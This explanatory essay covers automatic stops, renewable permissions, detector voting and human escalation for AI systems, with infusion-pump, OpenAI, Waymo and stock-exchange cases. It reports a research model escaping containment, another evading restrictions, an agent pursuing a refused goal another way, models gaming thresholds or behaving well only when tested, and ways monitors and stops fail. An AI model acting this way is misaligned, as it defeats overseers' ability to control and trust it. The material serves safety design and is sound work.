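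The monitor should send a renewal only after it has completed a check. If a timer sends renewals automatically, they will continue after the monitor has frozen, and the model will run unsupervised with valid permission. Each renewal also needs a serial number, so that nobody can record an old one and play it back. The computer that receives the renewals has to measure the expiry on its own clock, as the motor controller does.

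If the pump's model stops receiving renewals of its permission to run, the model should stop but the drug should keep flowing. An expired permission therefore leads to the same hold and handover as a failed check.

### How many detectors have to agree

A latched stop is expensive enough that a designer may not want to trigger it on one detector's word. Let each detector miss a fraction m of dangerous events and falsely trip on a fraction f of harmless ones. If the detectors err independently:

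- *any one of two* misses m² and falsely trips 1 − (1 − f)² of the time;
- *both of two* misses 1 − (1 − m)² and falsely trips f² of the time;
- *two of three* misses 3m²(1 − m) + m³ and falsely trips 3f²(1 − f) + f³ of the time.

With m at 5% and f at 1%, and one check a minute, this gives:

| Rule for stopping | Dangerous events missed | Harmless events that cause a stop | False stops in a day's 1,440 checks |
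|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 5% | 1% | 14 |
| Any one of two | 0.25% | 1.99% | 29 |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 0.01% | 0.14 |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 0.03% | 0.43 |

Adding a second detector reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Using three detectors and a majority vote reduces both compared with a single detector.

The best rule depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a false stop. Suppose one event in 1,000 is dangerous. Ignoring the price of the extra detector, the two-of-three rule then does the least expected harm of these rules when a missed danger is between about 2 and about 4,100 times as bad as a false stop. Above that range, the any-one-of-two rule is better. The range is so wide that a designer rarely needs a precise estimate of this ratio to choose a rule.

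The same calculation shows why the rungs of the ladder need different rules. If any one of the pump's three detectors can block a single proposal, only 0.0125% of dangerous proposals get through. This rule also blocks about 43 harmless proposals a day, but that does little harm because the model can propose again a minute later. If one alarm were also enough to freeze the task, a doctor would be called about 43 times a day, so the freeze requires two alarms.

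The system also needs a rule for counting a broken detector. If the software counts it as a vote to stop, an alarm from either of the two remaining detectors stops the system, which then misses 0.25% of dangers but has 29 false stops a day. If the software counts it as a vote to continue, both remaining detectors must agree, and the miss rate rises from 0.73% to 9.75%. Counting it as a vote to stop is the fail-secure choice, but the false stops will soon become intolerable, so the hospital will have to repair the detector within hours.

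All these figures hold only if the detectors err independently. If the misses of two detectors had a correlation of 0.39, like the errors of the nine language models described earlier, the any-one-of-two rule would miss 2.1% of dangers instead of 0.25%.

### An alert without a stop

On 20 September 2026 a research model at OpenAI reached outside its test environment. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert came about 12 minutes later and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes after that. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

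The run therefore continued for roughly 160 minutes after the model first got out. Detection took only 12 of those minutes, so a perfect detector would have shortened the incident by less than a tenth. Nearly all the delay came between the alert and the stop, which detectors' miss rates and false-alarm rates don't measure.

The acknowledgement may have made things look better than they were, because it confirmed that a person had received the alert but didn't stop the run. A safer design would start a countdown when the alert is raised and end the run when the countdown expires, unless somebody shows that the alert was false. Acknowledging the alert wouldn't stop the countdown.

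OpenAI had already adopted a rule of this kind. Under *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, teams pause a flagged activity unless someone shows within 30 minutes that the flag is false. If the rule applied to this run, the run exceeded the limit by about two hours. A time limit that people have to enforce can fail if they don't act. If the run's permission had expired automatically after 30 minutes, the run would have ended without anyone intervening.

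### A stop system that fails secure

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central stop system for its research computers. *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every job in which a research model produces output, whether for training, evaluation or data processing. The system ends a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. It should keep working when other systems fail, and if Control Room itself goes down, output stops.

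*OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes how monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model in training. When they find a problem, they raise an alert or, if the risk is high enough, pause the training job by sending its identification number to Control Room. The job must request any further output from the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped.

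This arrangement is close to renewable permission. The job has to keep requesting permission, so Control Room can stop it by refusing, without having to find it and shut it down. The engine caches recent answers so that it doesn't have to check with Control Room on every request, which means it may act on an outdated answer for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is working to shorten this delay until the stop is immediate.

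If Control Room fails, or someone disables or tampers with it, the engines reject all requests from the jobs it covers until it works again, so an attacker or a model gains nothing by disabling it. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI now monitors all activity by its most capable research models. If one of these models reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work.

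The drawback is that all this research depends on one service. If Control Room were available 99.9% of the time, research on the most capable models would stop for about nine hours a year. A training run can easily wait, but such outages would be much harder to accept in a public service that a hospital relies on. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models and is expanding to other research, but the company's public services have separate means of shutdown, according to 凤凰网.

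Stopping in 35 seconds is about 250 times faster than the manual stop in September, but whether that is fast enough depends on what the model controls. In 35 seconds, a model that writes 100 tokens a second could produce another 3,500 tokens, enough for many commands, and a car moving at 20 metres a second would travel 700 metres. A central stop therefore can't replace a monitor that checks each action before it happens.

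Any system of this type can still have two gaps. Ending a model's output doesn't end programs it has already started on other computers, so the operator also has to cancel the model's access keys and look for those programs. And even a working stop system does nothing if the monitor never sends the order. The September failure occurred somewhere along that path. Requiring the monitor to renew each job's permission would cover this case too, because the job would then stop if the monitor sent nothing.

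### Releasing the stop

In software, a *circuit breaker* is a program that automatically pauses an operation when it detects trouble, like the electrical device that cuts the current. On 4 March 2026, releasing one caused an outage at OpenAI.

OpenAI (2026) explains in its incident report that the breaker had paused part of the system that assigns computers to the company's models. The programs that plan these assignments kept running and queued changes based on increasingly outdated information about the system. When the breaker was released, all the queued changes ran at once, taking out of service many of the engines that run the models. Requests to several models were slow or failed for about 30 minutes, until engineers had reassigned the computers by hand.

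Each change might have been harmless by itself. Suppose a service has 100 computers and needs 80 of them, and switching a computer to another model takes it out of service for a few minutes. If 40 computers are switched one at a time over a day, at least 99 are always running, but if all 40 are switched at once, only 60 are left and the service fails.

OpenAI is adding safeguards so that queued actions can't run in large batches after a long pause. It also plans to make the state of its breakers easier to see and to detect when the planning programs' picture of the system has drifted from reality. The pump should instead discard its queue, as it does after a failed check. A safe release could go as follows:

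1. A person identifies the cause and confirms that it has gone.
2. The software deletes everything that accumulated during the stop.
3. It takes fresh readings and compares them with its records.
4. The model resumes on one pump with reduced permissions, while the detectors use a lower alarm threshold than usual.
5. If nothing goes wrong for a set time, the hospital restores full permissions and moves on to a few more pumps.

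OpenAI responded similarly with the long-running model that had evaded its restrictions. It paused access, used the failures to build new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. It then restored limited access.

OpenAI set stricter conditions for restarting after the September incident. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company suspended training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models, and would resume only after validating its fixes and doing more adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the protections. The pause lasted until 1 October. OpenAI did not resume the model involved and planned a new run in its place. That makes sense if training had already rewarded the unwanted behaviour, because closing the gap in the test environment wouldn't remove what the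 model had learned.

During the pause, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The person who wants to restart has to show that it is safe, even though stopping didn't require proof of danger. But the company still decides whether the evidence is good enough, and it loses money for as long as the stop lasts.

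### What stock exchanges do differently

American stock exchanges introduced automatic market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the present rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Falls of 7% stopped trading four times in March 2020.

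These halts have levels of increasing severity, but the lower levels don't latch, so trading resumes after 15 minutes whether or not anyone has found a cause. A timer suits a market because the halt itself can fix the problem by giving traders time to read the news, find money and cancel orders they no longer want. A blocked pressure line, however, is still blocked after 15 minutes. Automatic release suits faults that time alone can fix, and most faults in a learned model are not like that.

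Exchanges have also dealt with the queue problem. After a halt, they reopen each share with an auction instead of running the built-up orders one after another. The auction combines these orders and sets a single price at which the most shares can change hands. Traders can change or withdraw their orders before it takes place.

China's experience shows that a ladder of trading halts can make matters worse. In January 2016 its exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closure for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and on the second of those days it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the scheme. The usual explanation is that the thresholds were so close together that traders rushed to sell after the first halt, for fear of being unable to sell after the second. A learned model could also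 adapt to a stop it can predict, for example by splitting a large change into steps that each stay just below the threshold.

### Kill switches required by law

American politicians made several proposals in 2026 to require a *kill switch*, a means of shutting down a dangerous AI system quickly. The proposals differ mainly in who would control it. According to Stan, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which Senator Rand Paul blocked in September, would leave control with the companies. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that directs officials to promote a kill switch for the most capable models and to test it regularly. OpenAI's automatic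 stop failed two days later, which is a good argument for regular testing.

A company can usually act faster than a government department, and it knows its own system better. But it bears the cost of stopping, so it may wait too long. The two arrangements can be combined, so that the company could stop its system at any time and an official could order a stop that the company may not release alone. The option to slow a system down also matters. If the law allowed only full shutdown, officials would be reluctant to use it on a service that hospitals and banks depend on.

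Critics object that such a switch may not work. Large models run in data centres around the world, and the developer may not control all of them. Engineers design these centres to keep going when any one part fails, which also makes it harder for operators to shut a model down. Suppose a model runs in 20 data centres and each carries out a stop order with 99% reliability. If their failures are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one keeps running the model.

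Renewable permission answers part of this objection. If every copy of the model needs fresh permission each minute, nobody has to reach all 20 data centres, because each copy stops by itself when permission stops arriving. The developer would have to build this in before the emergency, with several independent sources of permission so that one broken computer didn't shut down the service worldwide. Stopping the model would then require all of those sources to stop sending permission, so they would need testing too.

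An automatic stop that relies on a permission check doesn't work on copies whose operators have removed the check. Anyone who has stolen a model's parameters, or downloaded published ones, can run the model without asking for permission. Stopping such a copy means finding the computers it runs on and persuading or forcing their owners to switch them off.

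## Passing decisions to people

After a stop, the software passes to a person the decision about what dose the patient should get. That person needs a clear question and enough time to decide well.

### What the nurse needs to know

At 04:20 the pump's model proposes raising the rate from 6.0 to 6.4 millilitres an hour, although the patient's blood pressure is already above its target. Two of the three detectors raise an alarm together, so the pump ignores the model, holds the rate at 6.0 and sends the nurse a message:

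| Part of the message | Content |
|---|---|
| What the model proposed | A rise from 6.0 to 6.4 millilitres an hour |
| Which check objected | Two detectors: the rate is unusually high for this pressure |
| Evidence | The pressure has risen for 15 minutes, and the pressure line and arm cuff agree |
| Options | Start the fallback controller now, or set a rate by hand within the doctor's order |
| Deadline | 04:22 |
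| If nobody answers | The fallback controller starts |

The pump may hold a rate for up to five minutes, but the hospital allows only two here because the pressure is already too high. Restarting the model is not an option because only a doctor may release it.

Many permission requests from AI agents show the command that the agent wants to run but not what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run setup.py, which looks routine but would run any code inside the script. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of the 290 reports of file damage that the paper analyses. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave them too little information. A better request would list the files that the command would change. The software can identify these files by first running the command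 in a disposable copy, as Tether does.

### When nobody answers

Suppose a hospital's software asks nurses to approve unusual doses. They answer 70% of requests in time, and when they answer they recognise 90% of the dangerous doses. If silence counts as approval, 37% of dangerous doses go through, made up of the 30% that get no answer in time and the 7% that nurses approve by mistake. If silence counts as refusal, only the 7% go through. Training the nurses to recognise every dangerous dose, while still counting silence as approval, would only lower the 37% to 30%.

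The system's default action when nobody responds determines whether the design is fail-secure. An adversary can prevent a response by sending so many requests that nobody gets to the one that matters.

Software that asks a person whenever it is unsure is fail-secure only if it blocks the action while the question is unanswered. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a prototype that asks the user if no rule covers an agent's action or if the program that classifies actions fails. Blocking the action may not be enough, however. If a pump can't hold one rate all night, for example, its default has to start something that can look after the patient.

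### Two minutes at the bedside

Suppose the nurse needs 40 seconds to hear the alarm and reach the bed, 35 to read the message and look at the patient, 15 to decide what to do and 20 to set the pump. The total is 110 seconds, which leaves ten seconds before the deadline. A nurse who first has to help another patient back into bed will miss it.

Real response times are close to this limit. Tong, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of an IoT-based intelligent infusion monitoring system*, report on two wards of a Chinese hospital where a device alerted nurses to blocked or irregular infusions. Over about 85,000 alerts, nurses took 2.12 minutes on average to resolve the problem. With a two-minute deadline, the fallback controller would probably often start before the nurse had finished. That is acceptable if the fallback is safe, but the design would be poor if the pump depended on the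 nurse.

The delay matters more for drugs like the one in the example. *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms* (Waterson and Bedner, 2019) studied the logs of 1,183 pumps in European hospitals, concentrating on four drugs that support the heart and blood pressure. Half of such a drug disappears from the blood within one to three minutes, so an interrupted infusion quickly becomes dangerous. Staff usually reacted within that time, but many responses were slower. The alarm didn't help staff decide which alarm to answer first, because these pumps sounded the same for a blocked antibiotic as for a blocked heart drug.

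### Taking back the wheel

Researchers have studied handovers most closely in cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. In one analysis it cites, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average between the request to take over and their first deliberate steering or braking. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer, so a time limit based on the average gives the slow ones too little time.

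In many experiments, drivers have seven seconds to take over, which some researchers consider too short for real traffic. Recommended limits range from 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies that allowed a comparison, the recommended limit exceeded the takeover time by six seconds on average, because a driver who has taken the wheel still needs time to steer round the obstacle. If the request comes much earlier, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

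People can't make some decisions fast enough. An average driver takes 2.72 seconds to touch the brake after being alerted to take over, and a car at 20 metres a second travels 54 metres in that time. If the car detects a stationary lorry 60 metres ahead and relies on the driver to brake, only six metres are left when the driver touches the pedal. The engineers therefore have to decide in advance that the car will brake by itself. A person can then decide what happens once it has stopped.

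### How many people it takes

Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents and each escalates one case in an eight-hour shift, which makes 125 cases an hour. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each case can clear 15 an hour, so nine reviewers can clear 135.

Nine reviewers would be too few because cases don't arrive evenly. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and varying handling times, 55% of cases would wait more than two minutes before a reviewer opened them. Three more reviewers would reduce that to 3%.

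Suppose one shared event, such as the failure of a payment service, triples the rate to 375 an hour. With nine reviewers, the backlog grows by 240 an hour, and a case that arrives at the end of the first hour waits 107 minutes. If the rate then returns to normal, the reviewers can clear only ten old cases an hour on top of the new ones, so they need 24 hours to clear the backlog from that one hour. Twelve reviewers would need about three and a half hours.

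Deadlines keep the queue short, but cases that expire receive the default decision. At the tripled rate, about 64% of cases would expire, so most cases in a surge would receive the default decision just when something has gone wrong.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco one Saturday, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs them to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

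Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that it had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and for hours the cars had little trouble. At about 5 pm requests rose well above the usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which they couldn't proceed without help, though the company says not all of these were at dark lights. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself.

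SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. It also reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one of them delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled taxis seems to count stops rather than cars. The city's own route for escalating problems also failed. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

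The cars' default was to wait until somebody answered. This was fail-secure in the narrow sense that no car entered the junction without confirmation, but a car stopped in a traffic lane is not in a safe state. Waymo had a better default for a lost connection to remote staff. In that case its cars look for a place to pull over, according to a company letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). They apparently didn't do this when the connection worked but no staff were free to answer.

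Waymo had few remote workers for an event of this kind. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. One worker for 43 cars is normally enough because an answer takes seconds and most cars resolve the situation before it arrives. But the ratio depends on cars sending requests at different times, and a power cut makes them send requests at the same time. Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo says it had introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment and was adapting them to its present scale.

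Waymo's remedy is to let staff make the decision once, by marking a region as blacked out. An alert warns them when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. A Waymo director says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This division of labour is sensible because a person can readily recognise a citywide power cut but would struggle to answer the same question at thousands of junctions.

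### One alarm every ten minutes

Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with overloaded operators for decades. Their main references are the American standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, a guide by an association of equipment users, whose fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) draws these limits from the standard and the guide's previous edition:

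| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in a flood (more than ten alarms in ten minutes) | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An operator needs the ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the plant respond before turning to the next alarm. The guidance also recommends giving about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

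By this standard, the nine reviewers are overloaded even on a normal day, when each gets 2.3 cases every ten minutes. Limiting each reviewer to one case every ten minutes would take 21 reviewers. The detector described earlier raises 1,010 alarms a day, most of them false, and would need seven people on duty around the clock. The limits come from large control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre says other industries must adjust them. Reviewers who don't have to watch for the effects of their decisions can probably handle more, but it is doubtful that they could handle a case every four minutes for a whole shift without a pause.

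Hospitals are far from these targets. In intensive care, fewer than 23% of alarms require any action, according to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*. Waterson and Bedner counted 4.5 pump alarms per infusion in critical care and 8.6 in children's intensive care.

### Is approval a formality?

Critics of human approval say that people soon click "yes" without reading. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Auto Mode's reviewing model blocked 89% of the same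 commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers also refused only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that Auto Mode let through. If either the testers or the model could have vetoed a command, together they would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous ones, hardly more than the model alone. Anthropic sells Auto Mode, so it has an interest in this result. The testers weren't protecting their own code, and engineers working on their own systems may do better. They would have to do much better to change the conclusion for this kind of request.

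Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it enough. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite earlier findings that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy, and that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. In their own survey of 203 developers, 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help, as the figure was 70% among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among the rest. For most types of action, developers of safety-critical systems approved without close review more often than other developers did. But approval doesn't always reflect trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes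 some repeated approvals to fatigue and pressure to deliver.

More requests can therefore mean less protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that sends a person hundreds of requests can have a worse outcome than one that sends five. By a rough estimate from Anthropic's figures, people at their early catch rate would stop about 15% of all dangerous actions if a guard referred only ten actions to them and these included 90% of the dangerous ones. If the guard referred every action, they would be stopping about 5% after 50 requests.

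Defenders of human approval answer that people notice problems nobody wrote a rule for. An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something the user never wanted, as happened to participants in *Let the Agent Do It?*. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned risky commands. Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Many of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they show that people read the plans.

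In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who judged every action separately blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions. Those who first set standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less, mainly because they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. Case-by-case judgement therefore worked better than the rules these participants set, but it still let through about two in five unrequested actions.

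The participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, probably because they had only 18 decisions to make, each in plain language, and over a third of the actions deserved refusal. (Some were also fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved.) People seem to be useful judges of whether an action fits their intentions, as long as they are asked rarely and can easily read the question. They are poor at finding one dangerous command in a long series of routine ones, so a program should do that instead. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

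### Making the person's job possible

The easiest improvement is to remove alarms that repeat often and need no action, which the IChemE Safety Centre calls "bad actors". Software can also group alarms that have the same cause. In a commentary, Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observes that some of Waymo's taxis were blocking one another, a problem that is hard to solve when each car's request is handled as a separate case. If a bad batch of tubing blocks the lines of six pumps, the nurse should get one message listing the six beds.

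Sorting alarms by urgency appears to help more than instruction does. In *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, nurses with a smartwatch that helped them sort alarms responded to the important ones in a median of 3.27 minutes, compared with 8.12 without it. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* found that a manual for intensive-care nurses raised the share of effective responses only from 38.9% to 46.93%. The comparison is loose because the two studies measured different things.

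The nurse also needs authority to stop the model without asking anyone. OpenAI's run in September 2026 continued for two and a half hours after staff acknowledged the alert. A rule letting the first person who sees an alert end the run would at least remove one reason to wait.

That authority is worth little if people get into trouble for using it. If a wrongly allowed dose is 200 times as bad as a needless refusal, as assumed earlier, a nurse should stop the model at a 0.5% chance of harm. If a reprimand makes a needless stop feel 20 times as bad, the threshold rises to 20/220, or 9%, and the nurse will allow many dangerous doses that the hospital would want stopped. Managers should therefore treat needless stops as normal, and check whether the alarm was at fault before they consider blaming the nurse.

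People make mistakes too, so the monitor should check their answers as it would any other proposal. If a tired nurse types 60 instead of 6.0, the monitor should reject the entry. Waymo says its cars reject unsafe suggestions from remote staff. Senator Markey's office reports that every company it asked made this claim, but that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on the claim.

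A person's refusal also has to hold. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several of an agent's requests, then saw it pursue the same goal in another way. The software should record the outcome the person refused to allow, not just the command, and withdraw the relevant permission if the agent keeps trying.

Finally, staff need practice, as Cloudflare's engineers did with their emergency access routes. A hospital could freeze a training pump at four in the morning without warning and time how long the nurse takes to respond to the alarm. It should also rehearse all 40 pumps disconnecting their models at once, because a ward that handles one escalation in 90 seconds may need an hour to handle 40. If the slower nurses regularly need more than two minutes, the hospital can simplify the message, add staff or let the fallback controller start immediately.

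## Testing whether the whole arrangement works

A surprise drill times only the nurse's response, but the patient depends on the whole sequence, from the first false reading to a dose that a doctor would accept. Each part can pass its own test while the whole sequence is still too slow or misses too much.

### What to measure

For its 40 pumps, the hospital could track these quantities:

| Quantity | How to measure it |
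|---|---|
| Missed dangers | Submit known dangerous proposals to pumps that have no patient attached, and count those that reach the motor |
| False stops | Count the freezes that a doctor later judges needless |
| Time from first sign to safe state | Start the clock at the first wrong reading in the log, not at the alarm |
| Escalations answered in time | Record the share answered before the deadline, with separate figures for nights and for surges |
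| Harm done by the stop itself | Compare patients in the hour after a needless stop with similar patients whose pumps kept running |

The measured response time depends heavily on when the clock starts. If a pressure line drifts slowly, the cumulative-sum test described earlier takes 23 minutes on average to raise an alarm. The freeze follows within a second, the nurse has two minutes to respond, and the excess drug may need another five minutes to wear off. The patient is at risk for about half an hour, but a test of the stop alone would measure only one second.

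Hospitals are likely to neglect the last row of the table, because few people expect a safety device to injure patients. With the two-of-three rule, each pump has 0.43 false stops a day, so 40 pumps have about 17. If one false stop in 500 harms a patient, false stops injure someone about once a month. The protection may still prevent more harm than it causes, but the hospital can't know that without counting these injuries.

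### Why good parts can make a weaker whole

Suppose the detectors notice 95% of dangerous events, the software then makes the right decision 98% of the time, and the stop works 99% of the time. If these rates are independent, the arrangement handles

0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 92%

of dangerous events. It fails on 8 in 100, although its worst part fails on only 5 in 100.

Even the 92% figure assumes that each part performs as well on the previous part's output as it did in its own test. Suppose that of every 100 dangerous events, the detectors notice 80 early and 15 late. The decision program is right 98% of the time on early alarms but only 60% on late ones, and the engineers tested it only on early ones. The whole arrangement then handles 87% of dangerous events, and none of the separate tests would have revealed the difference.

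Parts that each work as designed can also interfere with each other. The second patient's order limits changes in the rate to 20% a minute. If the fallback controller has to cut the rate by 30% and its commands pass through the same monitor, the monitor will reject the cut.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends testing safeguards both separately and together. Separate tests locate a weak component early, and combined tests can reveal faults that appear only when working components interact. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* likewise argues that a model's strong benchmark results don't establish that the system around it fails safely.

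### A failed check is not a low score

An overall score can hide the most important failure, where a language model identifies a fault correctly but recommends a forbidden action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas et al., 2026), a framework for testing the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants, therefore grades the proposed action separately from the diagnosis.

Each proposal has to pass five gates:

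- the record of the proposal is complete;
- the evidence is valid and current;
- the model understands the hazard well enough to justify the action;
- the action is within the model's authority and follows procedure;
- the predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

Only a proposal that passes all five receives a score,

A = 0.15s₁ + 0.15s₂ + 0.20s₃ + 0.30s₄ + 0.20s₅

where s₁ to s₄ grade the quality of the evidence, understanding, permissibility and consequences from 0 to 1, and s₅ grades usefulness.

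Suppose the pump's model proposes the ideal dose for the right reasons, but only a doctor may order that dose. An ordinary weighted average would give the proposal 0.80, because it scores zero for permissibility and full marks for everything else. A cautious proposal that broke no rule but scored 0.75 throughout would rank below it. ADMITBench gives the first proposal no score. Waiting, checking a reading and asking a person count as valid actions when the evidence is poor, so a model isn't penalised for caution in those cases.

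A forbidden proposal gets no score, which is different from a score of zero. If it scored zero, 99 perfect proposals and one forbidden one would average 0.99, which looks excellent. Leaving the forbidden proposal out raises the average to a perfect 1.00, so anyone who publishes the average must publish the number of failures next to it. Misra and colleagues therefore treat the score as secondary and call for counts of failures at each gate.

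The first release, from August 2026, covers a chemical reactor and a distillation column and includes no results for any model. The same team wrote both plant descriptions, and a verdict can be no more reliable than the description it is based on.

### Breaking things on purpose

In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a failure and observe what the rest of the system does.

| Injected fault | What should happen | A mistake this could expose |
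|---|---|---|
| Kill the monitor halfway through a check | The pump holds its rate, then starts the fallback | The monitor runs the five-minute timer, so the timer dies with it |
| Deliver pressure readings three minutes late | The monitor refuses every increase | The software counts a reading's age from its arrival, so old readings look new |
| Blank out the maximum rate in the rule file | The monitor keeps the last valid file | The program treats a blank as "no limit" |
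| Fill the disk, then restart the pump during a lockdown | The pump stays locked | The lock was never saved, so the restart clears it |

Faults also occur together. Twelve kinds of fault form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, and each combination can happen at many moments, so no hospital can test them all. It makes sense to start with pairs that one event could cause, such as a dip in the power supply that restarts both the monitor and the network.

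Choosing faults at random can be very inefficient. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, injected faults into driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. Several weeks of random injections produced no safety-critical failure, probably because such software recalculates its decisions many times a second and soon replaces a wrong value with a right one. The researchers then built a statistical model to predict which faults, in which traffic situations, would leave the car less room than it needed to stop. Using this model, they found 561 safety-critical faults in under four hours.

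A team that had tried only random faults could have concluded that the software was very robust. The researchers looked for the worst combinations, so 561 is not a failure rate. Engineers can use the results to decide what to repair, but the results are little help in estimating how often a car would crash.

### Replaying what went wrong before

Past incidents make good tests because they are known to be realistic. Cloudflare's engineers could feed the proxy an oversized feature file before every release, and Google's engineers could insert a policy with blank fields.

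OpenAI did something similar with a long-running model, replaying misbehaviour that its earlier tests had failed to predict, this time with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught more of it, and OpenAI judged the misses to be low in severity. The result is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI had developed the safeguards after studying those same incidents. A fairer test would withhold some incidents from the designers until the safeguards were finished.

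A recording also can't show what the agent would have tried if a new monitor had blocked one of its steps. To find out, testers need to restart the live agent from that step, preferably several times.

### Testing as an opponent would

Adversarial testers try to get a harmful action past all the layers at once. They may work for the developer or an outside company, or be members of the public who earn a reward for each flaw they find. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants outside assessors to have "grey box" access, meaning that they know something about how the safeguards work, and to study how agents interact with access controls and isolation under realistic conditions. Studying the whole system this way is more informative than attacking each filter separately, because an agent that can't get past a filter may find a way round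 it.

If testers fail to get through the defences, this shows that their effort was not enough, but it doesn't measure the probability that an attack will succeed. A hundred hours of failed attempts by five people is weak evidence of what a thousand people could do in a year.

Models may also recognise when they are being tested. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may do this more often than it believes. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its good results do not show how it will behave in ordinary use. Hiding test cases among ordinary tasks helps, as long as the test cases look ordinary too.

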